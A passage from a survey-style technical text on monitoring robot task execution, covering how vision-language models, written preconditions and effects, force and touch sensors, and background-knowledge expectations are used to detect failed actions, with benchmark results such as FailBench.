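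*PLanAR* (2026) similarly combines a classical planner with a model that checks which preconditions and effects hold. If the model rejects a planned gripper position, the robot switches to its wrist camera and checks again from close up.

### When written conditions help

Written conditions can also make a robot perform worse, if the model often misjudges them. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared two uses of vision-language models. In the first, the model answers yes-or-no questions about predicates and a classical planner chooses the actions, as in DKPROMPT. In the second, the model chooses the actions itself from the image. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison earlier, but their planner could replan, while their model wrote its plan once and never saw the results. In *ViPlan*, both methods could respond to new images.

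They used five openly available models and 75 tasks in each of two simulated settings, one with coloured blocks and one with a household robot. These are the average success rates:

| | Blocks, easy | Blocks, medium | Blocks, hard | Household, easy | Household, medium | Household, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers questions for a planner | 67% | 47% | 24% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Model chooses the actions | 22% | 6% | 1% | 58% | 27% | 18% |

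Across all difficulty levels, the planner with questions won 46% to 9% with the blocks but lost 5% to 34% in the household. The same reversal occurred with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2.

The predicates account for much of the difference between the blocks and household tasks. In the blocks tasks, the better models were almost always right about whether one block was on another or to its left. In the household tasks, even the strongest models scored below 90% on "next to", "open" and "reachable", and an episode can require up to 120 such judgements. If the model wrongly judges a precondition false, the planner may be unable to find a plan. If it wrongly judges one true, the robot keeps attempting an action it can't carry out. Reminding the model of its earlier answers had little effect.

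The household result is weaker evidence of the other method's visual ability than it seems. When Merler and colleagues gave one model blank images, its success at choosing actions fell from 16% to 4% in the blocks tasks but stayed at 24% in the household tasks. The model could apparently guess a sensible order of actions from the text, which also listed where hidden objects were. A success detector can't do this, because the instruction doesn't reveal whether a grasp succeeded. ViPlan therefore shows where planning with written conditions fails, but not that a generic question about success would have been more reliable.

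*SYMBOLIZER* (2026), which also uses ViPlan for evaluation, has a model first list the objects in a scene and then the predicates that hold for them.

### Keeping track of doubt

One way to reduce the damage from a wrong answer is not to treat it as certain. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, read the probabilities that the model gives to "true", "false" and "null", where "null" means that the image doesn't contain the answer. If "null" is the most likely, they set the probability *p* that the predicate is true to 0.5. Otherwise

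p = p(true) / (p(true) + p(false)).

Their system, RoVLaP, combines each new answer with what it believed before:

new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p).

If the robot's belief in "robot holds the cup" starts at 0.5 and the model outputs *p* = 0.8, the belief becomes 0.8. A second output of 0.8 raises it to about 0.94. An output of 0.5 leaves it unchanged.

RoVLaP then collects the most likely complete states until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, and looks for one plan that reaches the goal from all of them. In one task, where a bowl may or may not be inside a closed cabinet, the plan opens the cabinet first, which works in both cases. While the robot carries out the plan, RoVLaP replans if the states it planned for have become too unlikely, if the next action may be unsafe in one of them, or if the plan has ended without reaching the goal. A single contrary answer doesn't necessarily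 trigger replanning.

Azran and colleagues used the household tasks from ViPlan but withheld the information about hidden objects. All methods used GPT-4.1.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the actions | 20.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| Planner with yes-or-no answers | 40.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Planner with probabilities (RoVLaP) | 86.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |

The percentages are consistent with totals of only 15, 14 and 9 trials, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gain over yes-or-no answers is large at every level. This gain suggests that the poor household results in ViPlan came partly from requiring models to give a definite answer when the image was unclear.

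Azran and colleagues prove that the states RoVLaP plans for include the true state if the errors in its beliefs, added up over all predicates, stay below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, ten beliefs that are each off by 0.05 meet this condition, but twenty don't. Another weakness is that the update rule treats every image as independent evidence. In one of their examples, a radio stands behind the gripper and the model wrongly classifies the robot as holding a book. If the robot keeps looking from the same angle, three such answers at 0.8 confidence raise that belief to more than 0.98. Moving the camera, as VAP-TAMP does, would help.

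### Expectations from a language model

So far, people wrote the conditions. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, had a language model write them during the task. After it chooses the next skill, the language model continues the text from the word "Constraint:". For stacking a brown, a red and a green block, it produced this list:

| Step | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Pick up the red block | Robot is holding the red block |
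| Place it on the brown block | Red block is on the brown block |
| Pick up the green block | Robot is holding the green block; red block is on the brown block |
| Place it on the red block | Red block is on the brown block; green block is on the red block |

The third row lists a result of the second step that the fourth step will need. A classical monitor would derive this condition by regression, and the language model produced it from general knowledge about stacking.

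Every 0.2 seconds, the vision-language model BLIP-2 checks whether each constraint holds. As soon as it outputs "no" for one, the robot stops, and the language model receives that constraint and chooses a new step. If the tower collapses while the robot is fetching the green block, the robot can respond before it finishes fetching the block.

In the simulated stacking tasks, each block landed up to 3 cm from its target. In the hardest condition, the gripper also had a 10% chance per second of dropping a block.

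| Method | Inaccurate placing | Inaccurate placing and drops |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 31% | 21% |
| Repeat each step until a model judges it successful | 74% | 33% |
| Check and describe the scene after each step | 75% | 34% |
| DoReMi | 86% | 55% |
| Perfect feedback after each step | 91% | 64% |

The third row is Inner Monologue's method with BLIP-2 supplying the feedback. DoReMi differs in that it queries BLIP-2 about specific conditions and does so during the step, so the 21-point gap between them in the last column can't be credited to speed alone. The last row suggests that accuracy mattered a great deal, since correct information that arrived late helped more than BLIP-2's answers five times a second.

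In another task, a simulated humanoid robot carried a box that it might drop at any moment, and early detection mostly saved time. DoReMi succeeded in 94% of runs, and in 96% with a retrained BLIP-2. Perfect feedback after each step also gave 96%, but runs took 61 seconds on average, compared with 37 with the retrained BLIP-2. In a third task, the language model added the constraint that no obstacle stood in front of the robot. With many obstacles on the way, the robot reached the finish line in 90% of runs with DoReMi and in 40% with perfect feedback after each step, because that feedback arrived after the collision.

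DoReMi's list of constraints was adequate for a task that involved collecting several kinds of food, but BLIP-2 had trouble checking them in cluttered scenes. In the hardest version of the task, DoReMi's success rate was 37%. After Guo and colleagues trained BLIP-2 on 128 more pairs of images and text, its correct answers on a test for this task rose from 103 to 131 out of 138, and the robot's success rate rose to 91%. On a real humanoid, the success rate for the food task rose from 20% to 90%.

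### Expectations as programs

Some conditions are hard to judge from a single image, however the question is phrased. For example, whether a pan is level enough to keep a lobster in it depends on how far the pan tilts. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses GPT-4o to turn each condition into a short program that calculates the answer from measured positions.

GPT-4o first writes the next subgoal and two lists of conditions, one for while the robot is moving and one for when it has finished. DoReMi uses a single list for both stages, although a condition such as "robot is holding the red block" is always false while the robot is still reaching for the block. A second model then marks the relevant parts of the objects in the images, and the system reduces them to a few points in space, joined into lines or surfaces. GPT-4o receives the marked images and writes the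 program. After that, a tracker follows the points and the program runs on their positions, so the robot doesn't need GPT-4o again until the next subgoal.

For the pan, the program calculates the direction *n* perpendicular to its surface and the angle between *n* and the vertical:

angle = arccos(n_z / |n|),

where n_z is the vertical part of *n*. In the example that Zhou and colleagues give, the limit is 15 degrees. If *n* = (0.2, 0, 1), the pan tilts by about 11 degrees and the robot continues. If *n* = (0.3, 0, 1), it tilts by about 17 degrees, and the program returns "false" with a short text giving the reason. An engineer who thinks the limit is too strict can find it in the code and change it.

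The clearest gains came in tasks that depend on measuring or counting. A robot that had to sweep half of a pile of blocks into an area, give or take 10%, succeeded in 75% of runs with Code-as-Monitor and 17% with DoReMi. In a simulated tea-pouring task, the controller succeeded in 10% to 20% of runs without a monitor, depending on the disturbance, and in 30% to 50% with Code-as-Monitor. With DoReMi it never succeeded, because the vision-language model misjudged the teapot's tilt. The robot that relied on TPVQA's generic questions also did worse than it did without a monitor.

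The calculation is exact, but the positions and the choice of points it uses may be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues gave the system one camera view instead of two, its success at putting a book on a shelf fell from 65% to 40%. Parts of the book were hidden, and GPT-4o sometimes mistook a surface for a line. They measured task success, execution time and the computation required, but not how often the programs raised false alarms or missed failures.

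### The cost of writing effects

Written effects add little work for a robot that already has a classical planner, although they seem to bring back the task descriptions that success detectors were supposed to spare engineers from writing. The planner can't work without preconditions and effects, so the monitor can reuse them, and only the question templates are new. Azran and colleagues generate even the questions automatically. Engineers can also describe each action once and reuse the description across tasks. Zhang and colleagues used ten actions for all five of their household tasks, and a sixth task with the same actions would need only a new goal. In older systems, writing a perception program for each predicate took more work than describing the actions, and the vision-language model replaces those programs.

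This reply doesn't help a robot that runs a learned policy directly from an instruction, because such a robot has no action model, so someone or something has to write one. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could write one from short descriptions in plain English. GPT-4 wrote one action at a time and kept a list of the predicates it had invented so far. It then went through all the actions again with the complete list, since a predicate invented for a late action can reveal a precondition missing from an earlier one.

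GPT-4's descriptions of 41 actions, 22 of them for a household robot, contained 59 errors. Three were in notation and 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. For example, GPT-4 did not consider that something might be on top of an object the robot was to pick up. It also listed contradictory effects for mashing food in a blender, with the food both in the container and not in it. Graduate students who knew PDDL found the errors. GPT-4 then corrected all 56 factual errors after 59 comments in ordinary English, such as a reminder that a mashed item can no longer be picked up.

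Correcting the descriptions is much less work than writing more than 400 parameters and conditions by hand, and people have to do it only once. With the corrected descriptions, a classical planner found valid plans for 95% of the household tasks, compared with 15% when GPT-4 planned alone, though Guan and colleagues assumed that the robot knew the true state of every object. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

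Another way to avoid writing the conditions by hand is to have the robot learn them. Kim and co-workers describe a robot that learns visual preconditions and checks them before it acts. For example, it might notice that a plate is already in the microwave before it tries to put in a bowl of soup.

### Wrong and missing expectations

If a generated condition is wrong, the monitor raises a false alarm every time the action works. For example, one of the two contradictory effects in GPT-4's description of the blender would always appear to have failed. If a condition is missing, the monitor can't report its violation, however good the camera and the vision-language model are.

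Guan and colleagues could correct such errors because people read the descriptions before any robot used them. DoReMi and Code-as-Monitor write new conditions while the robot is working, when usually nobody is reading them. An example in the DoReMi paper shows errors that can go unnoticed. After the red block has fallen off the brown one, the language model's next step is to pick up the green block, under the constraint that the red block is on the brown one. That constraint is already false when the step begins. The following step is to place the red block, which the robot hasn't picked up. The example may contain a misprint, but a classical planner with correct preconditions could not have produced this sequence, because placing a block requires holding it.

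Defenders of explicit conditions can answer that a success detector also depends on expectations, but nobody can read them. If a detector classifies a half-open cabinet as open, an engineer has to infer this from a series of wrong verdicts. If a generated list of conditions for opening the cabinet lacks "cup is in view", an engineer can see the omission and correct it for every later run by adding one line. This requires the robot's developers to keep and review the generated conditions, because a system that writes a new list for each subgoal and then discards it can repeat the omission.

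Generated lists can also describe failures instead of successes. The system in *From Reaction to Anticipation* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) anticipates errors before the robot starts, such as a cup that has shifted or tilted or a bottle that the gripper holds only partly, so the robot can have a response ready for each. But such a list covers only the failures the model anticipated, whereas the success condition "robot holds the cup" is false after any failed grasp.

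## How reliable the verdicts are when no effects are stated

A success detector given only the instruction has to infer what to look for and then find it in the images. Developers usually test their detectors on recordings they collected or altered themselves, so a high score may depend on one camera position or one way of producing failures. In September 2026, Navasardyan and colleagues released FailBench, a benchmark that combines recordings from 14 public sources to test how well detectors work beyond their developers' own recordings.

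It contains 2,197 attempts, of which 1,176 failed and 1,021 succeeded. Twelve sources recorded real robots and two used simulators. About three quarters of the failures were unintended and happened while a policy or a remote operator was attempting the task. Most of the others were staged or made by editing recordings of successful attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues kept the original labels, checked about a quarter of the attempts by hand, and replaced any whose labels looked wrong or ambiguous.

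The 13 detectors tested were six general vision-language models, two general robotics models, and five models trained to detect failures. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest mean balanced accuracy, at 0.77. Gemma-4-31B, an openly available Google model, reached 0.75, GPT-4o reached 0.69, and Guardian, the best specialised detector, reached 0.63. These means give each source equal weight. If all attempts are pooled instead, Gemma is slightly ahead of Gemini, at 0.76 to 0.74.

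The scores varied widely between sources, as these six show:

| Source | Tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | Mean of all 13 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Tabletop tasks with staged failures | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL | Moving items from one bin to another | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| UR5-Fail | Picking, placing and pushing | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| ArmnetBench | Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding with low-cost arms | 0.71 | 0.60 |
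| RH20T | Many skills, with a person controlling the arm | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE | Assembly on a task board | 0.60 | 0.52 |

In *REASSEMBLE* (2025), people used a robot arm to pick, insert, remove and place 17 objects on a standard board for testing assembly. FailBench includes 124 of these actions, each filmed by three cameras. No detector scored above 0.60 in the main comparison, and most were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Navasardyan and colleagues reran the two best models on the same images, Gemma's score rose from 0.58 to 0.61 and Gemini's fell from 0.60 to 0.57. With so few recordings, differences of this size mean little.

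Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that detectors do well when an object's movement reveals the outcome, and perform close to chance when the outcome depends on physical contact. PhAIL fits the claim about movement, because 61 of its 67 failures are attempts that ran out of time, which probably left the item visibly in the wrong place. The measured evidence for the claim about contact comes mainly from REASSEMBLE. Navasardyan and colleagues did not label the other sources by the kind of evidence each attempt requires, and they mention that REASSEMBLE may also be hard because the parts are small or a judge needs to know the board.

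### Detectors trained on failures

All five specialised detectors scored below the general models that their developers had started from:

| Specialised detector | Its score | Score of its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| I-FailSense | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Guardian and I-FailSense each score nearly the same as their base models. I-FailSense and its base model both performed at chance level, so we can learn little about the effect of training by comparing them. Guardian's near tie depends on the two sources its developers built. Without them, Guardian scores 0.596 and its base model scores 0.639.

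The format of the recordings may explain part of Guardian's loss. Its developers' two sources supply images from before and after a single subtask, like its training data, whereas the other sources supply videos, mostly of whole attempts. An error in the test procedure is unlikely to explain the loss, because Guardian came close to its published results on its developers' sources, with 0.74 against 0.77 on one and 0.85 on the other.

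Extra training likewise did not improve Chen's detector RoboJev on unfamiliar robots and laboratories. Evidently, training on failures can help a model recognise the failures in one collection without making it more accurate elsewhere.

### The mix of failures and successes

RoboFAC-7B reached its published accuracy of about 81% only because failures made up most of its test set. It recognises every failure but only 6.7% of successes, so on a set of 100 failures and 900 successes it would be right only 16% of the time. The test set for ViFailback-8B, the model from *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, is even more uneven, with 445 failures and 55 successes. Answering "failed" every time would score 89% there, one point less than the reported score of ViFailback's base model.

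A working robot usually has the opposite mix. As an illustration, suppose that 900 of 1,000 actions succeed and that a detector is right about 77% of the failures and 77% of the successes:

| | Judged failed | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failed actions | 77 | 23 |
| 900 successful actions | 207 | 693 |

Only 77 of the 284 alarms, or 27%, are real. A robot that retries after every alarm would mostly repeat actions that had already worked.

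The errors also accumulate over a long plan. In a second illustration, a plan has twelve steps, every step succeeds, and the detector recognises 77% of successes. If its errors are independent, the chance that the robot finishes without a false alarm is

0.77¹² ≈ 0.04, or about 4%.

A run would average almost three false alarms. For a run to have a 90% chance of no false alarms, the detector would have to recognise 99.1% of successes.

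Independence between errors is a strong assumption, since the same camera often films several steps. If errors cluster on particular tasks or views, more than 4% of runs will have no false alarm, but other runs may get stuck. A detector that misclassifies a held cup because of the camera angle will probably do so again after the retry.

The same multiplication applies to checking stated effects. If each of the twelve steps requires two conditions, and a model recognises each true condition 95% of the time, only about 29% of successful runs pass without a false alarm. Checking stated effects is therefore more reliable over a long plan only if each judgement is much more accurate than a single verdict on the whole step.

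### How the wrong verdicts arise

To find out what goes wrong, Navasardyan and colleagues looked through some of the misjudged recordings. Where they could, they read the reasoning models had written before answering, mostly Gemma-4-31B's. They followed no fixed procedure and covered only a small share of the errors, so they present their findings as observations without statistical support.

Gemma often identified the evidence as unclear but still gave a verdict of success. After a failed attempt to stack objects, its reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another recording, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. The reasoning left open whether the toy was inside the drawer or just in front of it, but the verdict was success. In a third case, one camera made some grapes appear to be between the gripper's fingers, while two other cameras showed them on the table.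 Gemma received all three views and judged the grasp successful.

Other verdicts were based on the robot's approach instead of the outcome. Gemma accepted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. It also passed attempts that the initial scene made impossible, for example because a bowl was upside down or a knife lay across an opening.

Some reasoning included observations that did not match the images. In a recording of a robot trying to put an apple into a bowl, the apple falls from the gripper after about 63 seconds and the bowl stays empty. When Gemma checked its own answer, it described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl.

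Navasardyan and colleagues quantified only the length of Gemma's reasoning, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong verdicts and 1,464 for right ones. They conclude that the errors don't come from too little reasoning on the hard cases. But this correlation doesn't show what would happen if Gemma reasoned for longer about the same recording, because a difficult recording could cause both longer reasoning and more errors.

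Some counts are consistent with a bias toward reporting success. Seven of the 13 detectors recognised fewer than half of the 30 real failures from RoboFail, and Gemini recognised only 12. But the RoboFail videos include no successes, so the counts don't show whether the detectors are biased or generally unable to judge these videos.

Other detectors make the opposite error and mistake successes for failures. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B judged almost everything in FailBench a failure, and GPT-5, the judge for *OSCAR*, misjudged successes far more often than failures. Anyone using a detector therefore has to measure both kinds of error with the intended model, prompt and camera.

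Chen had one person label 200 videos from public robot datasets, and that person marked the outcome as unclear in 65 of them. On the other 135, four general models from OpenAI and Anthropic were right 93% to 94% of the time. A detector that must answer "yes" or "no" would have to guess on many of the unclear videos, whereas DKPROMPT and RoVLaP let the model report that the image is inconclusive.

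### Removing what the detector does not need

The decisive evidence often covers a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore added a step before the verdict. A first model receives four frames and the instruction, and draws a rectangle around the region that should show whether the robot succeeded. The system crops the images from fixed cameras to that rectangle and leaves those from moving cameras whole. The detector then judges the cropped recording with its usual prompt.

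With Gemini in both roles, cropping raised the mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797, a gain of 2.3 points before rounding. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0015). The score rose by 10.7 points on one simulated source with small objects in a wide view, but fell by 4.5 points on PhAIL. On the assembly recordings, it rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

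Cropping seems to help because it removes distractions. In a further comparison, Gemini drew the rectangle and Gemma judged. Gemma scored 0.768 on full images, 0.787 on cropped ones, and 0.784 when everything outside the rectangle was blacked out. Enlarging the cropped part to the original size brought no further gain, with a score of 0.774. Even the best of these versions reached only 0.65 on assembly.

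Drawing the rectangle is somewhat like stating an effect, because the first model has to locate the evidence. But nothing specifies what the rectangle should contain if the action worked, so the detector still has to infer that.

Combining models helped less. The detectors mostly made different mistakes, but a majority vote of the three best scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. The vote scored 0.55 on assembly.

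### The strongest models of late 2026

FailBench did not include the strongest models available when it appeared. Chen tested several of them on recordings from two sources that FailBench also uses, giving each model four frames per attempt. These are their balanced accuracies:

| Model | ArmnetBench, 268 attempts | RoboMeter, 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
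| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The newer models appear far better on ArmnetBench than the best detector in FailBench, which scored 0.78, but on RoboMeter they all scored below the 0.83 that Gemini 3 Flash had reached. Neither comparison is exact, because Navasardyan and colleagues used only part of each source. They took only attempts by the most successful policy from ArmnetBench and balanced failures and successes within each task, so a detector gained nothing from knowing which tasks usually fail. They left out unclear attempts and a robot with a moving camera from RoboMeter. The difference between the two columns is still informative, because the same models with the same number of frames were wrong about 7% of the time on ArmnetBench and 21% to 26% of the time on RoboMeter.

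Insertion itself doesn't seem to be the difficulty. The two ArmnetBench tasks on which both OpenAI models scored 96% are putting a ring on a peg and unclipping a cable, and the result of either action is probably visible from outside. Chen's tests include nothing like the assembly recordings, where a part may have stopped just short of its final position.

Small visual differences can also cause errors when nothing is hidden. Sudhakar and colleagues tested two earlier methods for judging which of two frames shows more progress. The methods were right 73% of the time on average when the frames were more than seven seconds apart, but only 56% of the time at the shortest gaps, of about a second. The model that Sudhakar and colleagues trained on the same policy's failures lost only two percentage points, so the images did contain enough information.

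### What a stated effect would change

If the action model for the grape task contains the effect "gripper holds the grapes", the monitor asks whether the gripper holds the grapes, so moving the arm to the right place is no longer enough. Likewise, the effect "bolt is fully inserted" rules out a bolt that the robot has only turned halfway. Questions about effects could prevent some of the errors in which a model judged the approach instead of the result, and DKPROMPT completed more tasks with them than with a general question about success. FailBench tested only general questions, so it can't show how many of its wrong verdicts questions about effects would correct.

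A more specific question doesn't help when the image lacks the detail needed to answer it. If the camera can't show the last millimetre of an insertion, the answer to "Is the bolt fully inserted?" is as uncertain as the answer to "Did the robot succeed?" But the programmer can choose another sensor, as with the robot waiter's mug. In the grape recording, the gripper's fingers never closed, so their position would have been enough to answer the question without an image.

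Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation*, compared sensors in this way for a robot in a chemistry laboratory. They wrote the tasks as behaviour trees, which are programs that arrange actions and condition checks in a fixed structure. For each condition, they trained a separate small model on each suitable sensor. In 50 trials per model on the real robot, the shares of correct verdicts were:

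| Condition | Camera | Depth camera | Force sensor in the wrist | Touch sensors in the fingers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sits properly on the vial | 88% | – | 96% | 82% |
| Cap is fully tightened | – | – | 94% | 76% |
| Rack is lined up with its holder | 95% | 80% | – | – |
| Rack is in its holder | 90% | – | 94% | – |

They did not use the camera to check whether the cap was tight, because even people could not tell from the images. The camera worked well for checking whether the rack was lined up, which happens before the rack touches anything. The best sensor therefore depends on the condition being checked.

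To reach this reliability, each model needed between 200 and 3,500 examples of each outcome, and a new condition would need new models. The camera model for the cap was right 98.8% of the time on its test images and 88% on the robot, so small specialised models also lose accuracy outside their test sets. The robot succeeded in 22 of 25 complete runs of the capping task. In two of the three failures, the program had wrongly concluded that the vial was sealed.

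### Reading force and touch

A force reading also needs interpretation, because resistance rises both when a plug reaches the end of its socket and when it jams at the entrance. *CoTacWAM* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a small network, separate from the policy, the recent history of touch, force and arm position. The network starts a correction only after the signs of failure have persisted. With the retries it triggered, the robot succeeded more often at inserting a plug and wiping a whiteboard.

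The expectation can also be a force. The system in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) predicts the force during an insertion and calls a person when the measured force differs too much from the prediction. It detected every failure with few false alarms. The small number of false alarms is the more informative result, because the developers had set the threshold so that the system would miss no failures.

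In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to control robot arms and gave it force readings as well as images. They instructed the model to assess whether there was contact, whether it was in the intended place, and whether it was developing as expected. Images help with the second question because a wrist force sensor measures the strength and direction of a load but can't locate the contact. In tests with 15 kinds of connector, they counted an insertion as successful only if the plug had reached its mechanical limit, regardless of how well seated it looked on camera. By this standard, 136 of 150 trials succeeded.

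In simulation, Shan and colleagues withheld the force readings from the model. Its average success rate on four contact tasks fell from 95% to 82.5%. For insertion, it fell only from 8 to 7 runs out of 10. With force readings, seven of the eight successes came while the model was adjusting the peg's alignment, whereas without them, all seven came from a hard final push that the instructions prescribed. These results measure how well the model controlled the robot, and the paper does not report how often it wrongly declared a task complete.

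The experiments with Astra also weaken the claim that written effects have an advantage because they can use other sensors, since a vision-language model can receive the same data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, gave Astra images from touch sensors, which record how an object deforms a soft pad. Average success rose from 76.3% to 93.8% on one set of simulated tasks and from 80.6% to 81.8% on another. Astra had no list of effects, though it did receive examples of successful attempts. In *Visible Touch* (2026), a policy with touch data tried again after failing to grasp a transparent tube, while the same kind of policy without touch data did not.

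The benefit of adding sensor data can depend on how it is used. Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *ProTracer*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the recorded movements of the arm and gripper along with the images. On 100 long recordings, 57 of them failures, adding the raw numbers raised accuracy only from 67% to 68%. When a program used the movements to choose the frames and also described the movements in words, accuracy rose to 87%. A Google model for robotics reached 88% from the images alone.

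On shorter recordings, the same method raised accuracy from 95.8% to 99.3%. The reported rates imply that this set had 406 failures and 49 successes, so always answering "failed" would have scored 89%. Without the images, the method scored 90%, which means the movements alone were of little use for the verdict.

In some cases the camera is the better sensor. A written check can evidently be very unreliable if it tests the wrong thing. Bedi (2026) simulated two tasks in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* and kept only attempts that the robot's own joint-based check had accepted as successful. The robot had failed in 238 of 500 accepted attempts to pass a cube from one arm to the other, and in 159 of 500 accepted attempts to insert a peg.

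Bedi then trained detectors to find these missed failures. For the peg, a detector that used joint movements found 65% of them, and one that used the peg's position and visible size in the last image found 94%. Adding force data made no measurable difference. The peg's position in the image helped because the failed attempts ended with the peg not seated near the socket. A peg that stopped a millimetre short would be harder to detect from the image. The joint-movement detector also had an advantage it would lack on a real robot, because it relied on tiny differences and the simulation had no sensor noise.

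The assembly recordings could provide a more direct test. *REASSEMBLE* includes force, torque and sound for the same actions on which the detectors in FailBench did little better than chance. Navasardyan and colleagues used only the images but propose adding the other signals to measure how much of the difficulty comes from relying on cameras.

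## Which failures each approach can notice

Suppose the robot puts the cup on the table but knocks over a glass on the way. A monitor that checks only the effects in the action table will report that the plan succeeded, because the robot is at the table, the cup is on it, and the gripper is empty, as expected. Better sensors wouldn't help, since no predicate in the action table refers to the glass.

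A vision-language model can describe a broken glass even if nobody listed broken glass as a possible failure, so supporters of the approach expect it to detect more kinds of failure than an explicit model of action effects. But its output may not mention the glass, depending on the prompt.

### Why a longer list is not enough

If an engineer added the predicate "glass is upright" to the action model, a monitor with state expectations would detect the fall, but it would also raise needless alarms about moved chairs. A monitor with regression expectations would still miss the fall, because no later step depends on the glass, unless the engineer also made "glass is upright" part of the goal. The action model therefore has to specify that the change matters, as well as name it.

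Even then, the monitor detects only one kind of damage to one object. It would miss a crack in a glass that stayed upright, or a scratch the robot made on the table. Each added predicate also needs grounding, and checking more conditions makes at least one perception error more likely.

*Robot Introspection with Bayesian Nonparametric Vector Autoregressive Hidden Markov Models* (2017) argues against trying to recognise specific failures, because robots can fail in infinitely many ways, covering even a few takes a lot of work, and causing failures on purpose to collect examples can put the robot at risk.

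A list of failures to check for can be adequate if the robot repeats one task in a controlled place. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory system that grasps motors and inserts cables. The system checks for eight kinds of anomaly, including those that occurred during the deployment. The developers chose a detection method for each. For example, a brightness test detects a failed lamp, and a vision-language model checks for foreign objects and motors that face the wrong way. A household robot encounters many more situations, so its developers can't rely on a few weeks of experience to complete the list.

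### Expectations from background knowledge

Some researchers have tried to give symbolic monitors more expectations without writing them separately for each action. Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2007), in *Semantic Knowledge-Based Execution Monitoring for Mobile Robots*, derived them from general knowledge about the robot's surroundings. Suppose the action "go to the office" has the single effect "robot is in the office". An ordinary monitor would compare this effect with the robot's estimate of its position, which may be wrong. With one general statement about offices, a program can derive something else to check:

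robot is in this room, this room is an office, every office contains a desk → this room contains a desk.

When a robot enters a room that should have a desk, Bouguerra and colleagues call the desk an implicit expectation because the action's description doesn't mention it. If the robot sees a sink and no desk, it has probably entered the wrong room. They tested the method on a real mobile robot indoors.

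*Monitoring the execution of robot plans using semantic knowledge* (2008) presents a logical and a probabilistic version of execution monitoring and reports tests of both in simulation and on real robots. The logical version uses LOOM, a standard system for representing knowledge, and assumes that actions have definite results and that sensing is reliable. Under these assumptions, a room without a visible desk can't be an office, but in a real building the desk may be behind the door. The probabilistic version therefore allows for uncertainty about the effects of actions, the sensor readings and the state of the world.

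Bayes' rule shows what difference this makes:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if office) / P(observation if other room).

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that it is in the office, and that it would see a desk in 80% of offices and 10% of other rooms. If it sees no desk, the odds that it is in the office fall from 9 to 9 × 0.2/0.9 = 2, a probability of 0.67, which is reason to look again. If a second, independent look also shows no desk, the probability falls to 0.31, and the robot has reason to doubt that it is in the office.

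Implicit expectations of this kind provide more evidence about an effect already in the action model. They don't cover the glass, since the cup's delivery doesn't imply that a glass is standing. To cover it, the robot needs a more general rule, for example that objects stay where they are unless somebody moves them.

*An Expectations Framework for Domestic Robot Assistants* (Karg and Kirsch, 2012) starts from the difficulty of defining failure. For instance, a person who leaves the room during a shared task may have given up or may be fetching something. Karg and Kirsch therefore gave a robot expectations, which they defined as any knowledge about how the world normally works, including physical laws and people's habits. Each expectation returns a value between 0 and 1, and the program averages these values to measure how normal the situation is.

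In one simulation, a robot in a kitchen with the table set for breakfast checked 15 expectations every two seconds. One was that the table would not move. The other 14 were that each of seven objects, such as a plate and a jar of jam, would not move and would not lie on the floor. On its way to the door, the robot hit the table and several objects fell. The normality value dropped to about 0.7, although nobody had described this accident or included it among the effects of driving. Karg and Kirsch point out that the same expectations would reveal damage from an earthquake or from a child throwing things.

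Two simple rules therefore covered many possible accidents, including the knocked-over glass if it rolls or falls to the floor. They would not cover a plate that cracks without moving. The robot detected some fallen objects only when it looked back, because they had been outside its field of view. Perception was easier than in a real kitchen, because the simulated detector supplied the name and position of every object in view.

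Averaging can also hide a serious event. In a plain average of fifteen expectations, one complete violation lowers the value only to 0.93. Karg and Kirsch acknowledge this problem and suggest monitoring critical conditions, such as smoke, separately. False alarms can occur when the robot is unsure what to expect. If it assigns a probability of 0.4 each to a person going to the refrigerator and to the oven, either choice gets a normality of only 0.4.

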